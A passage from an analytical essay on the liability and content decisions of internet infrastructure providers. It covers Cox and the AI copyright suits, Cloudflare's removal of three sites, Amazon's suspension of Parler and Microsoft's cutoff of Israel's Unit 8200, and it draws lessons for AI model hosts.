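Disney and other studios made that accusation against MiniMax, the Chinese developer of an image and video generator called Hailuo. They alleged that Hailuo's pictures of their characters often included costumes and backgrounds that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In May 2026 a federal judge in California let the studios proceed with claims of both direct and contributory infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). Direct claims can survive even when *Cox* defeats contributory claims. Another court dismissed music publishers' contributory claim against Meta but let them argue that Meta itself had stored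 unlicensed songs, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

A provider can argue that the user made the copy. In 2008 an appeals court in New York accepted this argument from Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded programs on its central servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. But that customer chose a particular program, whereas someone who asks Hailuo for "a superhero" may not have chosen a Disney character. The argument is stronger for a host that runs a published model unaltered than for MiniMax, which also trained the model it runs.

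*Cox* quickly affected claims that depended on users' infringement. In April 2025 a New York judge, Sidney Stein, had let newspapers sue over copying by ChatGPT users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). After *Cox*, the New York Times dropped that claim against OpenAI. Concord, a music publisher, had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over users' copying. The newspapers had conceded the point, so he did not have to decide whether a chatbot resembles an internet connection.

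Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think *Cox* was correct for conduits but needs further development for hosting platforms. In a longer article, which Sprigman (2026) reviews in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, they suggest asking whether a provider can stop infringement without compromising lawful use. Cox could not, because the transmission was over by the time a notice arrived and Cox could not verify the alleged infringement. YouTube, by contrast, can watch the video and take it down. Sprigman finds this persuasive but notes that they base the principle on their reading of the opinion's subtext, not on anything Thomas wrote.

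By that test, a company that rents out hardware resembles Cox, since it can only close the whole account. A developer that serves its own model is closer to YouTube, because it can block one request and answer the next. The comparison isn't exact, because a video stays on YouTube until someone removes it, while a chatbot has usually delivered its answer before the copyright owner hears of it. The provider can best prevent infringement by filtering for recognizable characters or passages in advance, though the filter will sometimes block a licensed use or a parody by mistake.

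### What "tailored" could mean for a host

How easily a plaintiff can show that a service was tailored to infringement depends on what counts as the service. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued the chipmaker over its software for building language models. The software included scripts that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a dataset that allegedly contained about 196,640 pirated books. Nvidia argued that its software as a whole was a general-purpose tool, like Cox's internet service. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar looked instead at the scripts, which the authors said had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and let the claim proceed. He also held that a company can induce infringement without advertising it, as Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains. The authors still have to prove their allegations, which a judge must assume are true at this stage.

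Book authors have tried a broader version of the argument against Microsoft, saying that the supercomputer it built to train OpenAI's models was "tailored" to OpenAI's needs. In a September brief, Microsoft (2026) replied that tailoring a machine to a customer is not tailoring it to infringement, because OpenAI could have used the same machine to train on licensed or public-domain books. Microsoft has the stronger argument under Thomas's definition. Its position is also compatible with Tigar's ruling, since a supercomputer can process any text, while the scripts allegedly fetched one pirated collection.

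Some hosts advertise open-weight models that never refuse a request. Novelists and security researchers have lawful reasons to want such a model, so the service as a whole is not tailored to infringement. A plaintiff who followed the Nvidia case would target something narrower, such as a version fine-tuned and sold only to draw one studio's characters.

The advertising creates a bigger risk, because it could be evidence of inducement. The Court relied on three facts against Grokster: it had courted former users of Napster (a file-sharing service that had lost in court), it had built no filters, and its advertising revenue grew with use. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough. Most inference providers earn more as customers use more, so revenue would prove little, and a court would look closely at which customers the host was trying to attract. "No refusals"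 suggests that the host doesn't care what customers do, which is not the same as encouraging them to infringe. An advertisement aimed at people that other services had stopped from copying Disney characters would be much more damaging. MiniMax had used the studios' characters in its own promotions, and the judge considered that enough for the contributory claim to proceed. A host's private messages could also matter, as the law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026).

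*Cox* does not settle liability outside copyright. In trademark law, a 1982 Supreme Court precedent still makes a supplier liable if it keeps serving someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge that precedent. Defamation and sexual images fall under other laws. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post, but whether it covers text or images that a model generates is disputed.

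### Protection without a duty to serve

The traditional argument for protecting carriers is that they give up the choice of what to carry. It seemed unfair to blame a telegraph company for the contents of messages it had to accept. Cox was protected even though it had kept that choice. By the time of the ruling, no federal net neutrality rule required it to carry all lawful traffic, and its power to terminate subscribers did not weaken its defense.

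An inference provider can therefore enforce a behavioral policy and still rely on *Cox* when a customer infringes, and the policy may even help its defense. Six days after the *Cox* ruling, a California court refused to dismiss a photographer's claims against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 takedown notices. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the judge distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge and inaction are not enough for liability. But if other courts follow it, a provider that ignores every complaint in the name of neutrality will run a greater risk than one that enforces some rules.

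Giving up prompt filters would do little to protect a provider from vicarious liability, which *Cox* left unchanged. Filtering makes it hard for a provider to deny that it can supervise its customers, but most courts consider the power to close an account sufficient control even without filters.

The plaintiff must also show that the provider profited directly from the infringement. Cox charged a flat monthly fee, and the Fourth Circuit cleared it of vicarious liability for that reason. Inference providers often charge by the token, so they earn money on every infringing answer, but that alone may not be enough. The Fourth Circuit was not persuaded by evidence that frequent infringers paid Cox more for extra data, since lawful streaming uses data too. A provider would be more likely to be liable if customers chose its service because it copied famous characters well.

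There is a good argument for giving providers both protection from liability and the freedom to choose their customers. If a company lost its protection by enforcing rules, it would have a reason to stop looking for abuse. But having both also lets a company turn away lawful customers for commercial reasons while taking no responsibility for those it keeps. In return for protection, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to publish their rules and give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, which is a much lighter duty than having to serve everyone.

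A provider will find it harder to claim both a speaker's protection and a carrier's when the dispute is about the output itself. A developer may invoke *Moody* to claim its model's answers as its own protected expression. If an answer defames someone or copies a novel, the developer will want to attribute it to the user who wrote the prompt. A court that has accepted the model's answers as the developer's expression has good reason to doubt that this one is the user's.

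## Cloudflare and three sites it stopped protecting

Cloudflare, an American company, runs a content delivery network (CDN), which sits between websites and their visitors. A site's owner keeps the pages on a host's servers and points the site's domain name at Cloudflare, so visitors' requests reach Cloudflare first. Cloudflare discards traffic that looks like an attack and answers other requests with a temporary copy of the page, fetching it from the host if it has no copy. It also hides the host's internet address, which makes it hard for attackers to bypass it.

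The usual attack is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a site with requests until real visitors can't get through. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that people can order one for as little as $10. Very large attacks are becoming common. Cloudflare counted 805 of more than one terabit per second in the second quarter of 2026, up from 130 in the first, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). A site that loses Cloudflare's protection is still on its host's machines, but determined attackers may keep it offline until another company protects it.

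This makes dropping a site an odd kind of sanction. In *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse*, a statement of Cloudflare's policy, Starzak points out that dropping a site removes harmful content only if somebody then attacks the site, and such an attack is a crime in most countries. By the end of 2022, Cloudflare had dropped a site in three well-known cases without a law or court order requiring it.

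### The Daily Stormer, August 2017

The Daily Stormer was a neo-Nazi website that Cloudflare had protected for years. In August 2017 a man drove a car into counterprotesters at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, killing Heather Heyer, and the site's coverage of the attack caused an outcry. GoDaddy, which registered the site's domain name, dropped it the following Monday. Gizmodo's *Cloudflare is No Longer Protecting Neo-Nazi Site The Daily Stormer* reports that the site moved the name to Google, which soon canceled it too. Cloudflare's staff argued about whether to drop the site as well.

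On Wednesday, August 16, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive, decided himself to drop the site. In an email to staff that Gizmodo published, he called it "an arbitrary decision" and admitted that it differed from what he had discussed with senior managers the day before. He wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and added, "No one should have that power." Cloudflare stopped protecting the site the same day, and neither the email nor his public post mentions any warning to the site.

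Prince's public post, *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, gave a more specific reason. The site's operators had claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their views, and Prince wrote that the company could not stay neutral after that. This reason concerned Cloudflare's reputation more than any danger to the public. Prince also argued that decisions about what may be online should follow public rules that people can know in advance. His own decision plainly failed that test, as he more or less admitted. He also disclosed that some of the first requests to drop the site had come from hackers who wanted to attack it without Cloudflare in the way.

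Axios' *Why Cloudflare's CEO took down The Daily Stormer* (2017) credits Cloudflare's decision with taking the site down. But the site also lost two domain registrations that week, and the effects are hard to separate. It soon returned through a Cloudflare competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process.

### 8chan, August 2019

In February 2019, Paine's *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* restated Cloudflare's belief that it should offer its services in a content-neutral way. Six months later, the company dropped 8chan, a forum with almost no moderation.

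On August 3 a gunman killed at least 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appeared to have posted a manifesto on 8chan just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince also linked the forum to earlier attacks on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and a synagogue in Poway, California. He gave the forum until midnight that day, and Savov (2019) reported the same deadline in *‘Cesspool of Hate’*. The forum was down by early Monday, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For ‘Cesspool Of Hate’ 8Chan After El Paso Shooting*.

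Prince conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He said Cloudflare would not protect platforms that were "lawless by design" and had directly inspired tragedies. This was closer to a rule than anything he had offered in 2017, because other forums could use it to judge whether Cloudflare might drop them, although 8chan learned of it only when it was dropped.

Prince expected little from the decision to drop 8chan. He wrote that the Daily Stormer was still available, with its operators boasting of more readers than ever, and that dropping 8chan would solve Cloudflare's problem but not the internet's. Vu and colleagues record that 8chan did reappear, but neither they nor Prince gives figures for how many readers either site lost or gained.

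### The policy of August 2022

By August 2022 Cloudflare faced a campaign to drop a third site, the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. On August 31 it published *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, a long explanation by Prince and Starzak of why it would not drop another site. The post divided the company's products into three groups with different rules.

The first group is hosting, where Cloudflare stores the content itself and may remove material that is illegal or harmful, including posts that incite violence or expose private information. It tries to act narrowly, so a shopping platform with millions of merchants would not lose its service because one merchant broke the rules. The second group is security services, such as protection from DDoS attacks. Cloudflare would end these only for legal reasons, such as sanctions or child sexual abuse material. If a court in one country banned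 a site, Cloudflare would generally block it only in that country. The third group includes the domain name system, the internet's address book. Cloudflare usually fights orders to block sites there, because a block would apply to the whole world.

The line between hosting and security follows from what each service can do. A host can delete one photograph or take a whole site's content offline, as Amazon did to the social network Parler in 2021. A company that only protects a site from attack must protect all of it or none.

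Prince and Starzak defended the line with two comparisons. A telephone company does not cut off a customer for saying racist things, and a fire department does not let a house burn because its owner is a bad person. The fire department comparison fits protection against attack better, because a fire department also prevents harm without spreading anyone's message. The telephone comparison leaves out the carrier's legal duty to serve, whereas Cloudflare has reserved the right to end service at its "sole discretion".

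Cloudflare's protection can also make a site's victims less safe. Because it hides who hosts a site, people with complaints often have to go through Cloudflare, which forwards them to the host and the site's owner. Cloudflare initially gave the Daily Stormer the contact details of people who had complained about it, exposing them to harassment. It changed the practice in 2017, and for some kinds of complaint, people can now ask it not to notify the site's owner. Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and cybercrime, objects that the approach still shelters criminals. It found forums for stolen card data and sellers of DDoS attacks using Cloudflare's name servers, which would mean that Cloudflare helps keep online some of the people behind the attacks it is meant to stop.

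### Kiwi Farms, three days later

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms harassed people they disliked, many of them transgender or disabled, and published their private information. Some of their targets killed themselves. On August 5, 2022, a forum member sent police in Ontario a false report that Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist, had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. On August 22, Sorrenti began a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

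Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms on September 3, three days after publishing the policy. Fortune (2022) called this an about-face. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince wrote that specific threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had been reporting posts to police in several jurisdictions for two weeks, but the danger was growing faster than the police were responding. Prince denied acting directly because of the campaign, but by his own account it had made the forum's users more aggressive, and Cloudflare blocked the forum because of that aggression.

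This time Cloudflare blocked the forum rather than only withdrawing its protection, and anyone who tried to reach the site through its network saw a page announcing the block. The forum's operator complained that he had received a vague suspension notice with no prior discussion, and that no police force had contacted him about a threat to life. Initial Charge (2022), a blog that quoted his statement, asked whether Cloudflare would restore service if he removed the illegal posts and cooperated with the police.

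If Prince meant "immediate threat to human life" as a rule, his explanation was incomplete, because it didn't say who would judge the threat, on what evidence, or whether the block would end when the threat did. He said that the August policy still stood, warned against treating the block as a precedent, and called for a fast procedure that companies and legal authorities could use in emergencies. He also wrote that Cloudflare should have waited for legal process in the two earlier cases, so blocking Kiwi Farms was the only one of the three decisions he still defended.

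In December 2022 Starzak came closer to stating a general test. She wrote that all three sites had inspired physical harm offline, and that neither the police nor companies that could act more precisely had dealt with it. This fits 8chan and Kiwi Farms well but the Daily Stormer badly, because Prince's stated reason in 2017 was the claim that Cloudflare secretly supported the site. The company's current policy page, *Our approach to abuse*, says that companies should generally offer protection against attack regardless of content, and it sets out no emergency exception.

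Cloudflare therefore made an exception for a threat to life in one case, and could do so again. It has used such exceptions sparingly since. In 2025 the company ended no services voluntarily, according to Cloudflare's *Transparency Report*. But in the second half of that year alone, it cut off 1,337 domains that were dedicated to child sexual abuse material or had failed to remove it. Cloudflare has thus been neutral about lawful content, while frequently enforcing against the clearest kind of illegal content.

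### Whether one removal invites demands for more

The best-known argument against dropping even a vile site is that the next request will be harder to refuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument within days of the Daily Stormer decision, as Morris (2017) reported in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*. Prince made it too, and wondered whether he would have to withdraw a statement Cloudflare had published since 2013, that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure. After judging one site, a company can no longer tell every government that it never judges content, and has to explain why the next site is different.

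Prince and Starzak wrote in 2022 that after each of the first two removals, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to have Cloudflare stop protecting human rights organizations, often quoting its own justifications back to it. If accurate, this was a serious drawback of the removals, and it affected people who had nothing to do with the Daily Stormer. But Prince and Starzak gave no figures, named no governments, and did not report that any of the attempts succeeded. They were also defending a decision to keep a customer.

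Activists may learn the same lesson as governments. Vu and colleagues collected 11,076 tweets from the campaign against Kiwi Farms. Tweets mentioning Cloudflare stopped once the company acted, but about a month later there were around 400 in one day, twice the earlier peak. Most of these appeared to come from a separate campaign with its own hashtag. The researchers treat the jump as a short-lived outlier, and one day of tweets can't show that the Kiwi Farms decision caused it.

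Cloudflare blocked 788 domains in particular countries in the first half of 2025 and 2,791 in the second half, under orders from courts and authorities outside the United States. Copyright orders in France and Britain and a new South Korean law account for nearly all the increase. Copyright owners and legislators would probably have sought these blocks even if Cloudflare had never dropped a site. The argument that dropping sites set a precedent remains plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly Cloudflare's own statements.

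### What dropping Kiwi Farms achieved

Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years for a research archive. They had its whole history from 2013 to the end of 2022, which came to 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users. To see where people went during outages, they added messages from the forum's Telegram channels, posts on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and estimates of daily visits to six of the forum's web addresses. They then compared the days before and after September 3.

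| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on Kiwi Farms |
|---|---|---|
| August 23 | Large DDoS attack | Posts fall about 35 percent, then recover the next day |
| August 26–28 | Internet providers discard its traffic | Silent for two days |
| September 3 | Cloudflare blocks it | Posts fall about 20 percent; site stays up at a Russian address |
| September 5 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, drops it | Russian address goes down and activity falls sharply |
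| September 18–26 | No working address | No posts for about a week |
| September 27 | Returns | Runs steadily for about a month |
| October 23–29 | Zayo, a major network operator, blocks it | No posts for another week |
| October 30 | Returns again | Activity settles at about half its former level |

Cloudflare's own decision had a modest effect. The 20 percent estimate is rough because DDoS-Guard acted too only two days later. The publicity drove a sevenfold rise in searches for the forum, and visits jumped before falling back. The forum went completely offline only after several other companies had withdrawn their services.

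By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all roughly halved. The researchers scored the change in daily posts at −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 would mean that every day after the block had fewer posts than every day before it. That score includes the weeks when nobody could post, so the halving better shows how the forum fared once it was back. Activity on Lolcow Farm did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the drop was part of a general decline in forums of this kind.

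The people who left were mostly casual users. Before the block, about 9 percent of users had written 80 percent of the posts. Roughly half of these frequent posters stayed, while 87 percent of everyone else left. Nearly 1,500 newcomers arrived. For the first two weeks, software rated their posts as two to two and a half times as toxic as usual, but their posts later settled to the same level as those of older members. Many users moved to Telegram during the outages but returned when the forum came back online.

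The forum survived largely because its owner was skilled and stubborn. He built his own defense against DDoS attacks, moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded, and routed its traffic through any network that would carry it. After the study period, the forum regained its old level of activity at least once, though for part of 2023 it was available mainly on the dark web. It was still operating in August 2025, when it joined 4chan in suing Britain's online safety regulator, according to 404 Media's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over its Age Verification Law*.

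Vu and colleagues conclude that the campaign failed if its aim was to close the forum, and that halving its activity may be the best result anyone could expect. They doubt that courts would do better. A regulator would need a separate order for each company, which would give the forum weeks or months to adapt between them. The private companies acted within days, but they did so without a judge or a hearing.

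Prince's stated aim was to interrupt an emergency, which is narrower than closing the forum. A week's interruption might have helped someone a great deal if the forum had just published their address. The researchers had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether it did. Halving the posts may not halve the harm if the most committed harassers stay. For the first two days after Cloudflare's block, when, according to Prince, the danger was greatest, anyone could still read the forum at its Russian address.

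### From a CDN to a model host

A CDN carries content from a speaker to a reader. The Daily Stormer's articles existed whether or not Cloudflare delivered them, so Cloudflare could withdraw only speed and protection. A model host, by contrast, provides the ability to produce the text. If it refuses to generate a threatening letter, the customer has to write the letter or find another model.

This weakens the case for neutrality that Cloudflare made in 2022. A model host's refusal takes effect without help from hackers and leaves the customer no more exposed to attack than before. It can also apply to a single request. By Cloudflare's own reasoning, inference therefore belongs with its hosting products, which have content rules, rather than with its security services. The same reasoning still supports neutrality for a company that rents out bare hardware, because such a company, like Cloudflare's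 security services, can only cut off a customer entirely.

The Kiwi Farms figures suggest that a single host's refusal would have little effect when others offer the same model. The forum's owner had to rebuild a chain of specialized services, which took him weeks. Switching between hosts of an open-weight model is much easier.

The precedent argument is weaker for inference. Most large model providers already refuse some lawful requests, so they cannot tell a government that they never judge content. They can still point to published rules and show that a demand falls outside them. A provider loses that defense too if its chief executive bans a customer because of a bad mood.

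Cloudflare's AI Gateway handles customers' calls to AI models, and in October 2026 the company added web search to those calls, according to *Birthday Week 2026* (2026). The same week, it promised more local open-source models in *One year later* (2026). Under the logic of its 2022 policy, Cloudflare could stay neutral when it passes a prompt to another company's model, but would need content rules for any model it runs itself.

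## Amazon and Parler, Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had just begun publishing some 250,000 leaked American diplomatic cables. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman had contacted Amazon about the site. The company denied that the government had influenced its decision and cited its terms of service. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not own the documents and could not have redacted so many of them carefully enough to protect innocent people. WikiLeaks moved to servers in Europe, and the cables stayed online.

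Unlike Cloudflare, Amazon could take a site offline by itself, and it did so again in January 2021 when it removed the social network Parler. In September 2025 Microsoft, also acting as a host, acted more selectively than Amazon had, against a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

### From the first complaint to the suspension

Parler opened in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter and promised to remove as little content as possible. It rented its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), AWS first complained on November 17, 2020, when it sent Parler two posts and asked whether they broke Parler's own rules. Two days later, Parler replied that it had referred one of them to its regular contact for investigation.

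Over the next seven weeks, AWS reported more than 100 other posts. One told readers to form militias and "acquire targets" for a civil war on January 20, the day of Joe Biden's inauguration. Another proposed assassinating liberal leaders, journalists and professional athletes starting the same day, and its writer claimed to have already planned an event. Others called for hanging named officials, shooting police officers, and killing Black and Jewish people. Parler said it had removed the posts AWS flagged, but AWS replied that Parler had done so late or only after several reminders.

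On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and new users poured into Parler, expecting him to follow. Parler's chief executive told AWS that the company had a backlog of 26,000 reports about posts that were still up, which Parler proposed to handle mainly with volunteers. On January 9 Apple and Google closed Parler's accounts, and AWS gave notice that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS offered to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. Parler went offline on the night of January 10.

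### Why the court would not intervene

Parler sued Amazon on January 11, and ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to make the company restore service while the case continued (FindLaw, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). A private company cannot violate the First Amendment, so Parler relied on its contract and on business law.

One clause of the contract let either side terminate if the other committed a serious breach and didn't fix it within 30 days of notice. Parler argued that Amazon owed it those 30 days. But the next clause let Amazon terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend the account, which it did whenever it determined that the customer was in breach. Amazon's acceptable use policy prohibited anything "otherwise objectionable", so a breach was easy to find. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts violated the policy.

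On this reading, the 30 days protect a customer only if Amazon chooses to wait. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani considered the legal question fairly easy but thought the outcome felt unfair. His co-author Goldman, a law professor, did not share that concern. They agreed that hosting contracts routinely favor the host in this way.

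Parler's antitrust claim in effect accused Amazon of not being neutral toward its customers. Dolmetsch and Day (2021), in *Parler sues Amazon over removal from servers after Capitol riot*, quote Parler's complaint that "Hang Mike Pence" had trended on Twitter while Amazon did not threaten to suspend Twitter's account. Parler alleged that Amazon wanted to protect Twitter from a competitor. The statute it invoked requires proof of an agreement, and Judge Rothstein found no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had discussed Parler. She also held that Parler and Twitter were not similarly situated. Amazon had signed a contract in December to host Twitter's feed but had not started, so it had no tweets to take down.

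Parler could at least search Twitter for similar posts, but a developer banned by an inference provider cannot read other customers' prompts to find a comparable case.

Parler's third claim, that Amazon had wrongly interfered with its business, failed largely because Amazon appeared to be exercising a contractual right. Rothstein then considered the harm to each side. Parler said it faced "extinction", but it had conceded that money could compensate much of the damage. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favored making Amazon host violent content so soon after the riot. She made no final ruling on any of the claims. Parler withdrew the federal suit and in March filed another in a Washington state court, where it portrayed Amazon as a bully (Parler, 2021).

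Amazon had also argued that Section 230 barred the antitrust claim because the statute protects companies that remove violent or otherwise objectionable material in good faith. Rothstein did not discuss this argument. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* calls it disturbing because it could protect a company accused of removing content to harm competition.

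### Where Parler and its users went

Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had told users to expect less than 12 hours of downtime because the company had never relied on Amazon's proprietary technology. Amazon quoted this in court as evidence that a suspension would do little harm. But Matze later said that the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and that Amazon's decision had put off other suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that when Rothstein ruled, Parler had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service. The network eventually returned through SkySilk, a small host in California.

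*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses the outage, which it dates from January 11 to February 25, to test whether removing a platform reduces demand for its content. The data came from two panels of Americans whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it record their browsing, about 77,000 on computers and 36,000 on phones. The recordings include people who read but don't post, whom studies of posts miss.

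The researchers matched 344 panelists who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 people who had hardly used Parler but had used other fringe platforms, such as Gab and Rumble. They matched the groups by demographics and earlier activity, then compared how each group's habits changed between December and the outage. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown, the difference between their changes is the effect of the shutdown.

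| Change in the chance that a Parler user visited on a given day | On computers | On phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Most of Parler's users moved to other platforms, and at least ten similar ones were available. By contrast, Kiwi Farms' main rival gained little when that forum went down. The sample is too small to rule out a modest net change in either direction. The comparison group is also imperfect, because its members were using the platforms that Parler's users moved to, and the influx may have changed their habits too.

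With the inauguration ten days away, Amazon said it wanted to stop people from using its machines to coordinate attacks. Scattering the users among other sites might have disrupted such plans even if they read as much as before. The study cannot show whether it did, because it measured visits to sites rather than violence.

The evidence for narrower measures is better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined bans on individuals rather than on a whole platform, and found that they reduced online attention to the people banned. Parler adopted stricter rules after its return, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became less toxic, although they linked to more questionable sources. Amazon had been asking Parler for better moderation since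 November. The threat of suspension may therefore have done more good than the suspension, although Parler also needed to satisfy Apple and Google.

### What Microsoft learned from its own records

Amazon could read Parler's posts because they were public, but Microsoft had to judge its customer, an Israeli military unit, after promising not to open the unit's files.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) cites sources who said the unit used the calls to choose bombing targets and to blackmail or detain people. Azure reportedly also helped transcribe and translate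 the calls, so the allegations concerned inference as well as storage.

Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that two reviews, one by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used Azure to harm people. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own machines, so this limit does not explain why the reviews missed them.

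After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on September 25, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the lawyers and Microsoft had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened the ministry's files. He said the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled the subscriptions concerned.

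Records of this kind can show how many terabytes a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services it pays for, but not whose voices are on a recording. Emails may show what employees believed a project was for. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) objects that the investigation left open what the unit had stored and how it used it. Microsoft therefore acted on a well-supported suspicion rather than proof. It sensibly tried to fill the gap by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use had been permissible, although an intelligence agency is unlikely to open its archive to a supplier.

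The method also depends heavily on tips. Smith thanked the Guardian for drawing on sources with "information we could not access". After reporters named a unit, a kind of data and a location, Microsoft knew which records to check and found in weeks what the earlier reviews had missed.

Internal records are only as reliable as the employees who write them. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's work. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not mention his departure. Its five reforms are mostly about what employees know and report, and none involves reading customers' data. They include closer review of national security contracts before signing, new oversight of employees' security clearances in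 some countries, and an anonymous reporting channel.

An inference provider that stores no prompts would be in much the same position. It could check a specific accusation against the customer's billing records, since transcribing millions of calls should show up as large charges. It would struggle to find a small operation, or one that nobody had reported.

### What Microsoft left running

Microsoft disabled services for Unit 8200 and kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including software, cloud storage, translation and cybersecurity. The unit lost access to large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the protest group No Azure for Apartheid called the decision unprecedented but complained to the Wall Street Journal that the "vast majority" of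 the military contract was intact.

The unit had probably moved the recordings by then. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's account that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands and moved the data hastily after the August article. Unnamed sources expected it to go to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military would comment, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the sources are right, Microsoft took away tools and future storage but not the archive, and the surveillance could continue once the unit rebuilt its system on Amazon's cloud.

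The move may also have made the data harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Amazon and Google hold contracts under Nimbus, an Israeli government cloud program, and built data centers in Israel for it. The Decoder, citing Globes, describes the purpose as keeping government and security data beyond foreign regulators' reach. The ministry's computing units have since shifted much of their work to those two companies.

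Data in the Netherlands is easier to challenge. In December 2026, two advocacy groups filed a Dutch privacy complaint against Microsoft over other data at its Dutch site, which they link to an Israeli government app used by Palestinians, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The same day, despite Microsoft's partial enforcement, a coalition of legal groups sent the company a second warning that its remaining contracts probably contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

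### A day's notice and six weeks of review

Parler had little more than a day to find a new host, though it had known about Amazon's complaints for almost eight weeks. Seven weeks passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement. Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision about a week before the public learned of it, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*.

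Microsoft's slower process was fairer because the company used outside lawyers, heard from the customer and published a summary, while Amazon's executives judged Parler themselves. However, the delay gave the Israeli unit time to move its files. Freezing the account in August would have prevented that, but it would have meant seizing a government's data based on a newspaper report.

The two cases differed partly because of the evidence each company had. Amazon could read the posts, and some of their writers had promised violence on a particular date. Microsoft had an allegation about files that were closed to it. Microsoft's customer also had separate subscriptions, so Microsoft could disable some of them, whereas the offending posts were spread throughout Parler's service.

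Bargaining power may also explain some of the difference in treatment. Parler was a young company with one product, while Israel's defense ministry is a large, long-standing customer. A state can also retaliate against a supplier that limits how it uses the supplier's products, as the Pentagon later did against Anthropic. A published procedure that applied to every customer would make it easier to tell whether a provider was being cautious about the evidence or deferring to a powerful customer.

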